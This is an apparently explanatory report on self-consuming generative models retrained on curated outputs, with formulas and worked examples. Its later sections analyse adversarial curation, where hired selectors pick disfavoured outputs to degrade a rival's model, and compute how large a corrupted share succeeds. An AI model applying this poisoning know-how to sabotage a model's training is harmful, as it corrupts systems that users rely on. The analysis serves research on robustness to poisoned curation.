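# Noisy and adversarial data curation in generative models retrained on their own output

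## How models come to be trained on their own selected outputs

A generative model is a computer program that learns the patterns in text, images or other data and then produces new examples of the same kind. ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney both run on generative models. Developers once trained these models almost entirely on things people had made. Now model output fills a good part of the web they collect from, and many developers also add synthetic data (model-made data) on purpose because good human data are running short. Researchers call it a self-consuming loop when each generation of a model learns wholly or partly from the previous generation's output.

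Much of that output is first selected, a step called curation, which decides what enters the next training set. A user keeps one picture out of four, or an automatic scorer discards the ugly ones. If the selectors choose faithfully, in theory the model drifts towards what its users like. But selectors can also be careless, have different tastes from the users they stand in for, or be paid by a competitor. Researchers who work on noisy and adversarial curation study where the model drifts in these cases and how much bad selection the retraining loop can tolerate.

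### The loop with nobody choosing

The loop first became notorious for a failure that can occur without selectors. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described how generated data pollute the next generation's training set, so that the next model learns a distorted picture of the world. They called this model collapse. The model first loses the rare cases at the edges of the data, the "tails". Later it settles on a distribution that has little in common with the original, often with much less variety.

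In the simplest case, sampling error alone can make successive models lose outputs. Suppose a model has a finite set of possible outputs, and each generation copies the output frequencies in M samples from its predecessor. An output with probability below 1/M appears, on average, less than once in those samples. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it probability zero, and no later generation can recover it. After enough generations, only one output remains. Shumailov and colleagues also list models' limited expressive power and imperfect training procedures as sources of error.

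In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned each generation of OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on text that the previous generation had written. Performance on the original Wikipedia text got worse, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that model collapse is less alarming than the headlines suggested. They reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. One figure showed an image model's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. One team called this collapse, while another took it as evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that many of the most pessimistic results assume developers delete all earlier data after every round, which the leading laboratories don't do. They do think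 the loss of rare data is a real threat.

In *From Collapse to Improvement*, Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) quantify the effect of fresh real data on a simplified language model that learns from n samples per round. Without fresh data, the model's expected squared error rises to n times that of the first model. If a tenth of each round's data are fresh, their formula caps the error at about five times that of the first model, however large n is. If the sample also grows from round to round, the error approaches zero. Collapse, in the broad sense of a loss of quality or diversity over generations of training on synthetic data, therefore depends heavily on what else is in the training set.

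### Four pictures and one click

People often select among one generation's outputs before the next generation trains on them, whereas all of the cases above assume no selection. On Midjourney's public channel on the chat service Discord, for example, a user types a request, gets four candidate images and asks for an enlarged version of the one they like. The channel's history therefore records which images people chose.

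Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *JourneyDB*, downloaded that history and assembled about 4.7 million images with the requests that produced them. According to Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, the dataset includes only the enlarged images, so anyone who trains on JourneyDB trains on images that users selected. Sun and colleagues are outside researchers who built the collection to test how well models understand generated images. Their dataset documents the selection step but is not evidence that Midjourney itself retrains on these clicks.

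Selection can also be partly automated. Ferbach and colleagues point to LAION-Aesthetics, a collection that includes synthetic images selected by a reward model, which is trained on people's judgements to predict which output they would prefer. People rated a first batch of images, and the model trained on those ratings then selected from a far larger batch.

To reason about this, Ferbach and colleagues need a rule for how people choose. They take the Bradley-Terry model, a standard one from statistics, in its extended form for more than two options. Give each output x a genuine reward r(x), a number for how much ordinary users like it. A selector who sees K options picks option k with probability

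$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

Users pick options with higher reward more often, but not always. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and denominator of the choice probability by the same factor. Suppose a generator makes plain pictures with e^r = 1 and lovely ones with e^r = 2. A user who sees one lovely picture and three plain ones picks the lovely one with probability 40% and each plain one with probability 20%.

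The developer then retrains the model to maximize the average log-probability of the selected outputs, which is the usual way to fit a generative model. If the model can represent any distribution and the supply of selected examples is unlimited, the best fit is exactly the distribution of the selected outputs. In that case, every change from one round to the next comes from the selection.

### What faithful selection does

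Write p_t(x) for the probability that the model produces x in round t. With exact copying, the new probability is the old one times a factor that compares x with K−1 random rivals from the same model:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_{K-1})}}\right]$$

The K on top is there because x could sit in any of the K places. The factor can never exceed K, so a user who sees four pictures can at most quadruple the frequency of a favourite in one round. When K is large, the rivals average out, the sum below the line comes close to K times the model's mean value of e^r, and the formula simplifies:

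$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Outputs with above-average e^r become more common and the rest become rarer. Suppose 10% of the imaginary generator's pictures are lovely at first. After one round of faithful selection, the share rises to 13% if users choose between two options, about 15% with four, and about 18% in the large-K limit. In that limit, the odds of a lovely picture double every round, so the share is above 99% after ten rounds.

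Ferbach and colleagues prove that the improvement is general. In each round, the expected value of e^r rises by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where r_* is the highest reward among the outputs that the first model can produce. The proof is short. For K given options, the gap between the expected e^r of the picked option and the plain average of e^r over all K equals the sum of squared differences in e^r over all pairs, divided by K times the total of e^r. Each squared difference averages twice the variance, there are K(K−1)/2 pairs, and the total cannot exceed K e^{r_*}. Multiply out and the bound appears. (Some of the inequality signs in the paper's proof point the wrong way. It is a misprint, and the stated result is right.)

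As long as the variance in that bound is positive, meaning people like some of the model's outputs better than others, selection raises the average. The average can't exceed e^{r_*}, so the variance must shrink to zero, and the loop settles only when everything the model produces has the same reward. Ferbach and colleagues show that if the first model gives positive probability to the outputs people like best, the loop converges on those outputs alone, in the proportions they had at the start.

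The loop can't discover anything new, since r_* is the best the first model could already do and selection only makes it more common. The model also loses all its variety except the variety among equally top-rated outputs. Several of the definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues collected would count this as collapse, even though users are satisfied. *When AI Eats Itself (2024)* reports a similar problem in practice, that cherry-picking good synthetic data raises the data's quality but narrows the range of what the model generates. Unpopular outputs disappear here because people keep passing them over, whereas Shumailov and colleagues describe rare outputs disappearing by accident.

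There is also a close link to the way developers deliberately train models on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer has a reward r and a starting model p_0, and looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_0)$$

The second term is a penalty for departing from the starting model. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The exact solution is π(x) proportional to p_0(x)e^{r(x)/β}. In the loop with large K, every round multiplies the probability of x by e^{r(x)} and rescales, so after t rounds p_t(x) is proportional to p_0(x)e^{t·r(x)}. The two expressions match when β = 1/t, so t rounds of selecting and retraining produce the same model as preference training with a penalty weight of 1/t. After ten rounds this weight is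 a tenth of what it was after one, and it keeps falling towards zero. If one output's reward is one unit higher than another's, ten rounds increase the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of e^{10}, about 22,000.

The equivalence holds even if nobody estimates the reward or keeps the rejected pictures. A developer who scrapes the web for images that people chose to enlarge and post is unintentionally doing preference training, and those people's choices determine the objective.

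### What the result takes for granted

The theorem assumes that the model has unlimited capacity and fits its data perfectly, which rules out all the errors that drive collapse in the work of Shumailov and colleagues. In a real loop, selection would favour preferred outputs while finite sampling dropped rare ones at random, so an excellent but rare output might vanish before selection had made it common. The match with preference training requires a large K, while Midjourney's K is four. This matters less, because e^r still rises and the loop still converges for any K of two or more, only more slowly. The result above also assumes training on selected outputs alone. More generally, a weight λ sets the mix, with real data making up 1/(1+λ) of training. Ferbach and colleagues show that with enough real data in every round, the model stays near its starting point while its reward still improves.

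Most of the theory assumes that everyone chooses by the same reward r and that r never changes. This is a reasonable starting point, but more depends on it than on any other assumption. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let r change. In their model, users' tastes shift a little each round towards the average of what the generator shows them. Without real data, the loop then has a possible steady state for every output, in which the model produces only that output and users have come to prefer it. An output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's distribution and users' tastes takes over. If taste does follow exposure like this, what users like best is partly a product of the loop, and it becomes hard to say which preferences a faithful selection should reflect. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that AI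 writing assistants shift their users' opinions and style, but it is much less clear how fast such shifts happen and whether they are strong enough to matter over a few rounds of retraining.

### Careless, skewed and hostile selectors

If the people clicking supply the objective, it matters who they are. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add bad selections to the loop in the most direct way. A corrupted share φ of the selections follows some other reward, r̃(x), and the remaining 1−φ follows the genuine one:

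$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = (1-\varphi)\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_j e^{r(x_j)}} + \varphi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde r(x_j)}}$$

The corrupted reward r̃ can be anything, which lets one formula cover cases that differ a great deal in real life.

Random noise is error unrelated to the quality of the output, as when a user in a hurry enlarges whichever picture is nearest the cursor. In the formula, r̃ is then a constant, so the corrupted selector picks each of the K options equally often.

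Systematic error favours certain outputs even when nobody intends harm, as with the human ratings behind LAION-Aesthetics. Ferbach and colleagues note that, according to the documentation of the underlying dataset, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the raters were not a diverse group and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Even if these raters reported their own taste honestly, their r̃ differs from the r of the wider public in a consistent direction. Ferbach and colleagues suspect a similar skew in JourneyDB.

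Adversarial curation means deliberately selecting outputs to move a model away from what users like. Wei and Zhang describe a hypothetical case in which two platforms compete for the same users. One platform knows from its own records what those users prefer, so it hires people to go to the rival's site and pick the outputs that ordinary users would pass over. The rival retrains on these choices, and its product slowly gets worse. The attacker would need little more than user accounts and time.

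Adversarial curation resembles data poisoning, an older attack in which someone slips malicious examples into a training set. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, distinguish poisoning from model collapse by intent, since a poisoner deliberately crafts harmful data while collapse comes from natural drift. Adversarial curation falls somewhere between the two. An attacker deliberately chooses the training examples, but the model itself produced all of them, so a filter that looks for foreign or doctored examples would find none.

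When the imaginary generator shows one lovely picture and three plain ones, faithful users pick the lovely one 40% of the time. That falls to 37% if a fifth of the selections are random clicks, and to about 35% if that fifth instead comes from people whose preferences are exactly reversed. The difference between careless and malicious users is small on a single choice, but the retraining loop compounds it. A corrupted reward also need not be an exact reversal of the genuine one.

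Wei and Zhang define two kinds of robustness to corrupted selections. Strong robustness means that the model still converges on the outputs users like best, as it would without the corruption; that is, the expected value of e^r, where r is the genuine reward, still rises to e^{r_*}. Weak robustness means only that this expected value never falls below its level in the original data. The imaginary generator started with 10% lovely pictures. If it reaches 100% despite the corrupted selections, it is strongly robust. If it fluctuates between 11% and 14% however long it runs, it is weakly robust. Users are then no worse off than with a model of the original data, but their selections have improved the results very little.

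## Theory: when corrupted selections stop a model from improving

The damage a corrupted minority does depends on its size and on what it picks. Wei and Zhang analyze this by applying their mixed selection rule in each round of retraining and tracking the expected value of e^r across rounds. Both the corrupted share φ and the corrupted reward r̃ may change between rounds, so an attacker can adapt. The results below assume the developer trains only on selected outputs, because Wei and Zhang handle real data in a separate lemma.

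The formulas are easier to read with two names. Call e^{r(x)} the genuine weight of an output x, and e^{r̃(x)} its corrupted weight.

### One round of retraining

Under faithful selection, each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor that compares it with its rivals. With two groups of selectors, the next training set is a blend of what each group picked, so the new factor is a weighted average of the two groups' factors. If K is large, the rivals average out for both groups. Wei and Zhang state the result as their Lemma 3.1:

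$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\varphi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

The imaginary generator again produces 10% lovely pictures, with a genuine weight of 2, and 90% plain ones, with a weight of 1, so the average weight is 1.1. Suppose a fifth of the selections come from people with reversed tastes, who give lovely pictures a corrupted weight of 1 and plain ones 2, for an average of 1.9. One round then multiplies the probability of a lovely picture by 0.8 × 2/1.1 + 0.2 × 1/1.9, or about 1.56. The lovely share rises to 15.6%, compared with 18.2% if everyone selects by the genuine weights.

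The same update gives the change in the expected genuine weight. Multiply both sides by e^{r(x)} and sum over all outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] = (1-\varphi)\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

By the definition of variance, E[e^{2r}] equals Var(e^r) plus the square of E[e^r]. By the definition of covariance, E[e^r e^{r̃}] equals Cov(e^r, e^{r̃}) plus the product of the two averages. Substitute both, subtract the old average, and this remains:

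$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] - \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] = (1-\varphi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

In the large-K limit this is an exact equality, with no bounds or approximations.

The first term is the effect of honest selectors. It is never negative, and it is large when the model's outputs differ a lot in how much users like them. The second term is the effect of corrupted selectors, and it has the same sign as the covariance. The covariance is positive if corrupted selectors tend to give more than average weight to the outputs that users like more than average, and negative if they tend to give those outputs less than average weight.

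The formula is also symmetric, since swapping r with r̃ and φ with 1−φ leaves the update unchanged. It therefore applies equally to saboteurs and to a minority who honestly like different things, and one group counts as corrupted only because the analysis tracks e^r rather than e^{r̃}. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) studies loops of this kind in which curators have different preferences.

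### Noise, bias and opposition

In the simplest case, a selector clicks at random. Its r̃ is constant and so has zero covariance with anything, which makes the second term vanish. The first term is multiplied by 1−φ, so if a fifth of the clicks are random, the model loses a fifth of that round's gain. This is true for any K, because random clicks on a model's outputs reproduce the model's own distribution.

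Mild bias usually leaves the covariance positive. The raters behind LAION-Aesthetics came from a narrow group, but if they broadly agreed with the wider public about which images were ugly, their selections would still have raised the average. They would have raised it less than a representative group's selections, and part of their effect would have been to favor the raters' own tastes.

Opposition makes the covariance negative. The table shows the large-K update for the imaginary generator when four-fifths of the selections are faithful and the remaining fifth varies.

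| The remaining fifth of selections | Covariance in the first round | Lovely pictures after one round | After ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful (weights 2 and 1) | +0.09 | 18.2% | 99.1% |
| Same taste, but weaker (1.5 and 1) | +0.045 | 17.4% | 98.4% |
| Random clicks (1 and 1) | 0 | 16.5% | 96.2% |
| Reversed taste (1 and 2) | −0.09 | 15.6% | 86.6% |

The order is what the covariance predicts. But the lovely share keeps rising even in the last row.

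### What Wei and Zhang conclude

Wei and Zhang don't use the exact formula. Their Lemma 3.3 gives a lower and an upper bound on the expected genuine weight, meant to hold for any number of options K:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\left[(1-\varphi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^{r})}{e^{r_{\max}}} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde r})}{e^{\tilde r_{\min}}}\right]$$

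$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \le \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\left[(1-\varphi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^{r})}{e^{r_{\min}}} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde r})}{e^{\tilde r_{\max}}}\right]$$

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest genuine rewards among the model's current outputs, and r̃_min and r̃_max are the corresponding values for the corrupted reward. When φ = 0, the lower bound reduces to the one Ferbach and colleagues proved for faithful selection.

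The lemma implies that if the covariance is zero or positive, the expected reward rises and converges to its maximum, so the loop is robust. If the covariance is negative, the lemma does not guarantee this, and the expected reward may oscillate and move away from the maximum.

### Negative covariance is not yet failure

The second conclusion is worded carefully, and it would be easy to read too much into it. A negative covariance makes the second term negative, but the first term is still positive, and the reward rises whenever

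$$(1-\varphi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} > \varphi\,\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde r})|}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

For example, the fifth with reversed tastes makes the covariance negative in every round, yet the generator still ends up making only lovely pictures. This follows from Wei and Zhang's lower bound. With a lovely share s, the variance is s(1−s) and the covariance is −s(1−s), so the square bracket in the lower bound is s(1−s) × (0.8/2 − 0.2/1), which is positive until s reaches 100%. The lower bound is sound here because with only two kinds of picture, every disagreement goes the same way. This loop is strongly robust, for any K of two or more, against people who want the exact opposite of what users want.

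The same φ can lead to a different outcome. Suppose the hostile fifth almost never picks a lovely picture, instead of merely leaning towards plain ones. With large K, the lovely share then climbs from 10% to about 60% and stays there. Users are better off than at the start, so the loop is weakly robust, but about 40% of the pictures remain plain. If users also prefer lovely pictures only slightly, with a genuine weight of 1.1 instead of 2, the same hostile fifth drives the lovely share to zero, cutting it by at least about 12% every round.

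More generally, halving the differences in genuine weight cuts the variance in the formula to a quarter but the covariance only to a half. Honest selection therefore weakens faster than corrupted selection as users become indifferent. An attacker can easily shift a generator whose outputs users find almost equally good, though this also does those users little harm. The concern is greater over many rounds, since small losses can add up if the attacker keeps finding new ones.

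The reward doesn't oscillate in any of these examples. With two kinds of picture and a fixed r̃, the share of lovely pictures moves steadily towards one level. The model also allows attackers to change their target between rounds, which could make the reward go up and down.

Wei and Zhang design their attacks to make the covariance as negative as possible, within limits on how far r̃ may depart from r. By the exact formula, the quantity to minimise is instead the covariance divided by E[e^{r̃}]. The division removes the effect of adding a constant to r̃, which scales the covariance without changing any choices.

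### A gap in the published proof

Lemma 3.3 has a mistake. Wei and Zhang use the same constants in their preprint and in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, so the published version has the mistake too.

The proof starts well. Write g_i and c_i for the genuine and corrupted weights of option i. For K given options, the expected genuine weight of a corrupted selector's pick differs from the plain average of the K options by exactly

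$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i<j}(g_i-g_j)(c_i-c_j)}{c_1+\dots+c_K}$$

If the selector is honest, c_i = g_i, so every product becomes a square and the sum reduces to the one in Ferbach and colleagues' proof. Since squares are never negative, replacing the denominator with its largest possible value gives a valid lower bound.

For corrupted selectors, Wei and Zhang's proof gets a conservative lower bound by dividing the covariance by the largest corrupted weight if the covariance is positive and by the smallest if it is negative. But the proof then merges the two cases into one claim that always divides by the smallest weight. When the covariance is positive, this makes the lower bound larger than the proof has established. The upper bound has the same fault in reverse.

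The error matters because the two bounds can contradict each other. Suppose a fifth of the imaginary generator's selectors are enthusiasts, who agree with everyone else that lovely pictures are better but give them a corrupted weight of 10, against 1 for plain ones. The covariance is +0.81. In the large-K limit, the lemma then implies that the expected genuine weight rises by at least 0.198 and by at most 0.088. The exact formula gives a true rise of 0.151, which violates both bounds.

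Correcting the constants would fix this example, but the two cases have a second problem. Replacing the denominator with a constant is safe only if all the products in the sum have the same sign. Each product is positive when the corrupted selectors rank that pair of outputs as users do, and negative when they rank it the other way. Real selectors will agree with users about some pairs and disagree about others. If the agreements have large denominators and the disagreements small ones, the corrupted selectors can lower the reward even though the covariance is positive.

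This can happen with K = 4, as on Midjourney. Imagine a generator that makes portraits, landscapes and cartoons equally often:

| | Genuine weight | Corrupted weight | How often corrupted selectors pick it, K = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portraits | 1.05 | 1 | 4% |
| Landscapes | 1.00 | 10 | 23% |
| Cartoons | 1.03 | 100 | 73% |

The covariance is positive, at +0.03, because the huge corrupted weight of cartoons dominates it and users like cartoons slightly more than average. But corrupted selectors already pick a cartoon nearly every time they see one among the four pictures, so the extra weight hardly changes their picks. About one set in five has no cartoon, and then they usually pick a landscape, which users like least. Their picks have an average genuine weight of 1.024, below the model's average of 1.027. If they make a fifth of the selections, the expected genuine weight falls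 by about 0.0003 in the next round, whereas under Lemma 3.3 it should rise by at least 0.0047. With very large K it would have risen slightly, as the exact formula requires.

This example shows that non-negative covariance does not guarantee improvement when there are few options, though the fall is tiny and the example had to be built for the purpose.

Lemma B.2, a companion lemma in Wei and Zhang's appendix, has a simpler error. It claims that the expected genuine weight rises by at least φ times the covariance, but it omits the division by E[e^{r̃}]. Subtracting a large constant from r̃ changes nobody's choices but shrinks any negative covariance towards zero. Taken literally, the lemma would therefore prove that no attacker can ever lower the reward. Wei and Zhang's result on mixing in real data relies on this lemma.

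### What survives

With many options to choose from, the exact formula can replace Lemma 3.3 and avoids the faulty step. The expected reward rises in any round with zero or positive covariance, as long as some selectors are honest and the outputs differ in quality. If the covariance is negative, the expected reward may rise or fall. So Wei and Zhang's qualitative claim about a single round is right in the large-K limit.

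A version of this condition holds exactly for smaller K. The next model copies the selected outputs, so its expected genuine weight is 1−φ times the average for honest picks plus φ times the average for corrupted picks. Honest picks are at least as good as the model's average output. Corrupted selectors therefore help or hurt depending on whether users like their picks more or less than the model's average output. In the large-K limit, this is equivalent to checking the sign of the covariance, but with two or four options the two conditions can differ, as they do with the cartoons.

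Whatever the value of K, the corrupted selectors' picks can't lower the average if they never reverse a pair, meaning that they never give more weight to the output users like less. Every product in the sum is then zero or positive. This case is common and includes both random clickers and the enthusiasts. The lower bound in Lemma 3.3 is then valid with the largest corrupted weight in place of the smallest.

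Wei and Zhang also claim that non-negative covariance makes the expected reward converge to its maximum. This long-run claim is less well supported, because an expected reward that rises every round can level off below the maximum, even with large K.

Suppose a generator makes 5% superb pictures, 50% good ones and 45% poor ones, with genuine weights of 21, 20 and 18. A fifth of the selectors are corrupted and give the three kinds weights of 1, 5 and 4. They agree with users that good pictures beat poor ones, but they dislike the superb ones, perhaps because those look strange at first. The covariance between the genuine and corrupted weights starts at about +0.15 and provably stays positive in every later round. The expected genuine weight starts at 19.15 and rises each round, while the superb share falls from 5% to 4.6% in the first round and then towards zero. The loop converges to only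 good pictures, with an expected genuine weight of 20, below the 21 that only superb pictures would give.

The covariance doesn't capture this because it averages over all the model's outputs. Most of this generator's pictures are good or poor, and on those the corrupted selectors agree with users. Superb pictures are too rare to affect the average much, so the model can lose them while every round looks like progress. A developer who monitored only average user satisfaction would see it rise and level off, as it would in a healthy loop.

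In the large-K limit, then, non-negative covariance in every round secures weak robustness, since the expected reward never falls below where it started. It doesn't secure strong robustness. For that, what matters is how the corrupted selectors treat the very best outputs. By the large-K update, one round multiplies the share of the best outputs by

$$(1-\varphi)\frac{e^{r_*}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \varphi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

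where r_* is the highest genuine reward available and e^{r̃} is the average corrupted weight of the outputs that have it. If the corrupted selectors give those outputs at least average weight in every round, the second fraction is at least one. The first fraction is above one until the model produces nothing else. The best outputs then gain share for as long as there is anything left to gain, and the loop is strongly robust for any fixed φ below one, whatever the corrupted selectors do with the rest. Random clickers satisfy this as well, which is why noise alone slows the loop without changing where it ends.

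If the corrupted selectors give the best outputs less than average weight, the honest selectors have to make up the difference. They do so in the reversed-taste example but not in the one with superb pictures, although the corrupted share is one fifth in both. Superb pictures have only 5% more genuine weight than good ones, which isn't enough to offset a fifth of the selectors avoiding them.

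## Theory: how large a corrupted share can be absorbed

When corrupted selectors avoid the best outputs, the honest ones have to compensate by an amount that depends on the corrupted share φ. Wei and Zhang don't say how large φ can get before the honest selectors fail. The thresholds below, for a generator with only two outputs, follow exactly from their selection rule, but they are this report's own calculation, not results Wei and Zhang published.

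Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A and B. Genuine users weight A against B at 4 to 1, so a user who sees one of each picks A 80% of the time. The corrupted selectors are adversaries who weight B against A at b to 1. If b = 1, they choose at random, and if b = 4, their preferences are the exact reverse of the users'. As b grows further, they come closer to picking B whenever they see it. The developer trains only on selected outputs. The covariance is negative for every b above 1, so its sign doesn't determine the outcome.

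### Two options at a time

Let p be A's share of the model's outputs. With K = 2, a selector sees two As with probability p² and can only pick A. With probability 2p(1−p) the selector sees one of each, and A wins with probability

$$w = 0.8(1-\varphi) + \frac{\varphi}{1+b}$$

The next share is therefore p² + 2p(1−p)w, which rearranges to

$$p_{t+1} - p_t = p_t(1-p_t)(2w-1)$$

Whether A spreads or dies out depends only on w, the share of mixed pairs it wins. If w is above one half, A ends up as the model's only output, however rare it was at the start, and if w is below one half, A disappears. The two outputs can coexist in the long run only if w is exactly one half.

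Against opponents with b = 4, w equals 0.8 − 0.6φ, which is above one half when φ is below 0.5, so the larger group wins. Opponents who always pick B reduce w to 0.8(1 − φ) and win with more than 37.5% of the selections. They can win as a minority because genuine users pick B in a fifth of mixed pairs, while these opponents never pick A in such pairs. As before, random clickers only slow the rise.

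Below the threshold A always wins eventually, but this can take many rounds. Starting from a 10% share, A passes 90% after 8 rounds if all selections are faithful, and after 13 if 40% are random clicks. If that 40% comes from opponents with b = 4, it takes 37 rounds. With these opponents, A has only 26% of the outputs after ten rounds, compared with 99% under faithful selection, so the loop's theoretical strong robustness would be little help to a developer who stopped retraining then.

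The abrupt switch at the threshold is an example of a more general result. Zhao and colleagues prove that a loop without real data converges when raters' choices vary randomly around one shared reward, but that its endpoint is unstable to bounded changes in that reward. In the two-output example, the mixed crowd acts like a single selector who weights A to B in the ratio w to 1−w. Near φ = 0.5, with b = 4, a tiny change in φ moves that ratio from just above one to just below, and the endpoint flips from all A to all B.

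### More options to choose from

Midjourney shows four images, and an automatic scorer can compare hundreds. With more than two options, the outcome depends on how common B already is. A useful test is therefore whether B can recover when it is almost gone.

A rare B nearly always appears alone among K−1 As. The chance that a set contains one is about K times B's share. A genuine user who sees such a set picks B with probability 1/(4K−3), and an opponent does so with probability b/(b+K−1). One round therefore multiplies B's share by

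$$K\left[\frac{1-\varphi}{4K-3} + \varphi\,\frac{b}{b+K-1}\right]$$

B dies out if this factor is below one, which happens when

$$\varphi < \frac{3}{4b-1}\cdot\frac{b+K-1}{K}$$

The same argument with the roles reversed gives the φ above which A dies out. Between the two thresholds, both outputs survive.

| | K = 2 | K = 4 | Unlimited K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opponents weight B at 4 to 1: B dies out below | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
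| Opponents weight B at 4 to 1: A dies out above | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Opponents always pick B: B dies out below | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Opponents always pick B: A dies out above | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.75 |

So when an interface shows four pictures instead of two, determined opponents need only half the share to keep B from disappearing.

This is because selectors change the training set most when they pick something rare. If nearly all the pictures are As, a genuine user who picks an A adds another of what the model already makes. An opponent who picks the only B among K pictures can raise B's share by a factor of up to K, the largest increase selection can produce for any output. Even if genuine users never picked B, opponents who always did would multiply its share by Kφ each round. The threshold against such opponents can therefore never exceed 1/K, however strongly users prefer A. Opponents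 with b = 4 gain less from a long list of options, because the As together eventually outweigh the one B. Their boost levels off at a factor of 4, so the threshold levels off at 0.2.

Genuine users benefit in the same way once A becomes the rare output, so the threshold for losing A rises with K. A larger K therefore makes it easier for opponents to spoil part of the output but harder for them to take all of it. For example, if opponents always pick B and φ = 0.3, A's final share of the outputs is 100% when K = 2, about 63% when K = 4 and 60% when K is unlimited. If φ = 0.45, the corresponding shares are 0%, about 27% and 40%.

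Wei and colleagues find that a larger K only speeds up convergence if everyone has the same preferences, but if two groups have opposed preferences, K also changes what the loop converges to.

For unlimited K and b = 4, the endpoint has a simple formula. One round multiplies A's share by 4(1−φ)/(1+3p) + φ/(4−3p) and B's share by (1−φ)/(1+3p) + 4φ/(4−3p). The shares stop moving when the two factors are equal, which gives

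$$p = \frac{4-5\varphi}{3}$$

for φ between 0.2 and 0.8. At φ = 0.3, A settles at 83%. It settles there from above as well as from below. If the original data were half As, users end up better off and the loop is weakly robust. If the original data were 95% As, the same opponents make the model worse than its data, and the loop isn't even weakly robust. A tolerable corrupted share therefore depends partly on how good the model was to begin with.

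Unlimited K is an idealisation, as Zhao and colleagues note, since nobody can look through infinitely many candidates. This assumption makes little difference for moderate opponents. With 100 candidates, the threshold for b = 4 is 20.6%, close to the limit of 20%. In the limit, any number of opponents who always pick B can keep it from disappearing, but with 100 candidates they need 0.75% of the selections. That may be a handful of accounts on a small platform and thousands on a large one.

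The threshold also depends on how strongly users prefer A. If they weighted A at 1.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, the threshold against determined opponents with four options would fall from 18.75% to 8.3%. These percentages are not forecasts for a real image generator, which has far more than two outputs and whose opponents may not agree on what to promote.

### The same equation with no attacker

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) considers two groups that want different things, such as factual accuracy and creativity, without either being hostile. A fraction q of selections follows one reward, r₁, and the rest follows another, r₂. In the large-K limit, the update is the same as Wei and Zhang's, with q in place of 1−φ, r₁ in place of r and r₂ in place of r̃.

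Ferbach and colleagues showed that selection by one reward drives out everything except the top-rated outputs. Falahati and colleagues ask whether this update can preserve some variety without any fresh real data when selection uses two rewards.

A group's basin is the set of outputs whose reward is within ε of the best that group could get. The analysis assumes that the two groups' basins don't overlap, that the first model gives some probability to each, and that every round multiplies the share of any output outside both basins by a factor below a fixed constant less than one. The total share outside the basins then shrinks geometrically, which leaves only the split between the two basins to be determined.

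The split would be easy to predict if each group picked only from its own basin. In practice a group sometimes picks an output from the other's, which Falahati and colleagues call leakage. Let Δ₁ be the gap in r₁ between the first group's favourites and the other basin, up to the tolerance ε, and define Δ₂ in the same way for the second group. The leakage factors are

$$\kappa_1 = e^{-(\Delta_1-2\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa_2 = e^{-(\Delta_2-2\varepsilon)}$$

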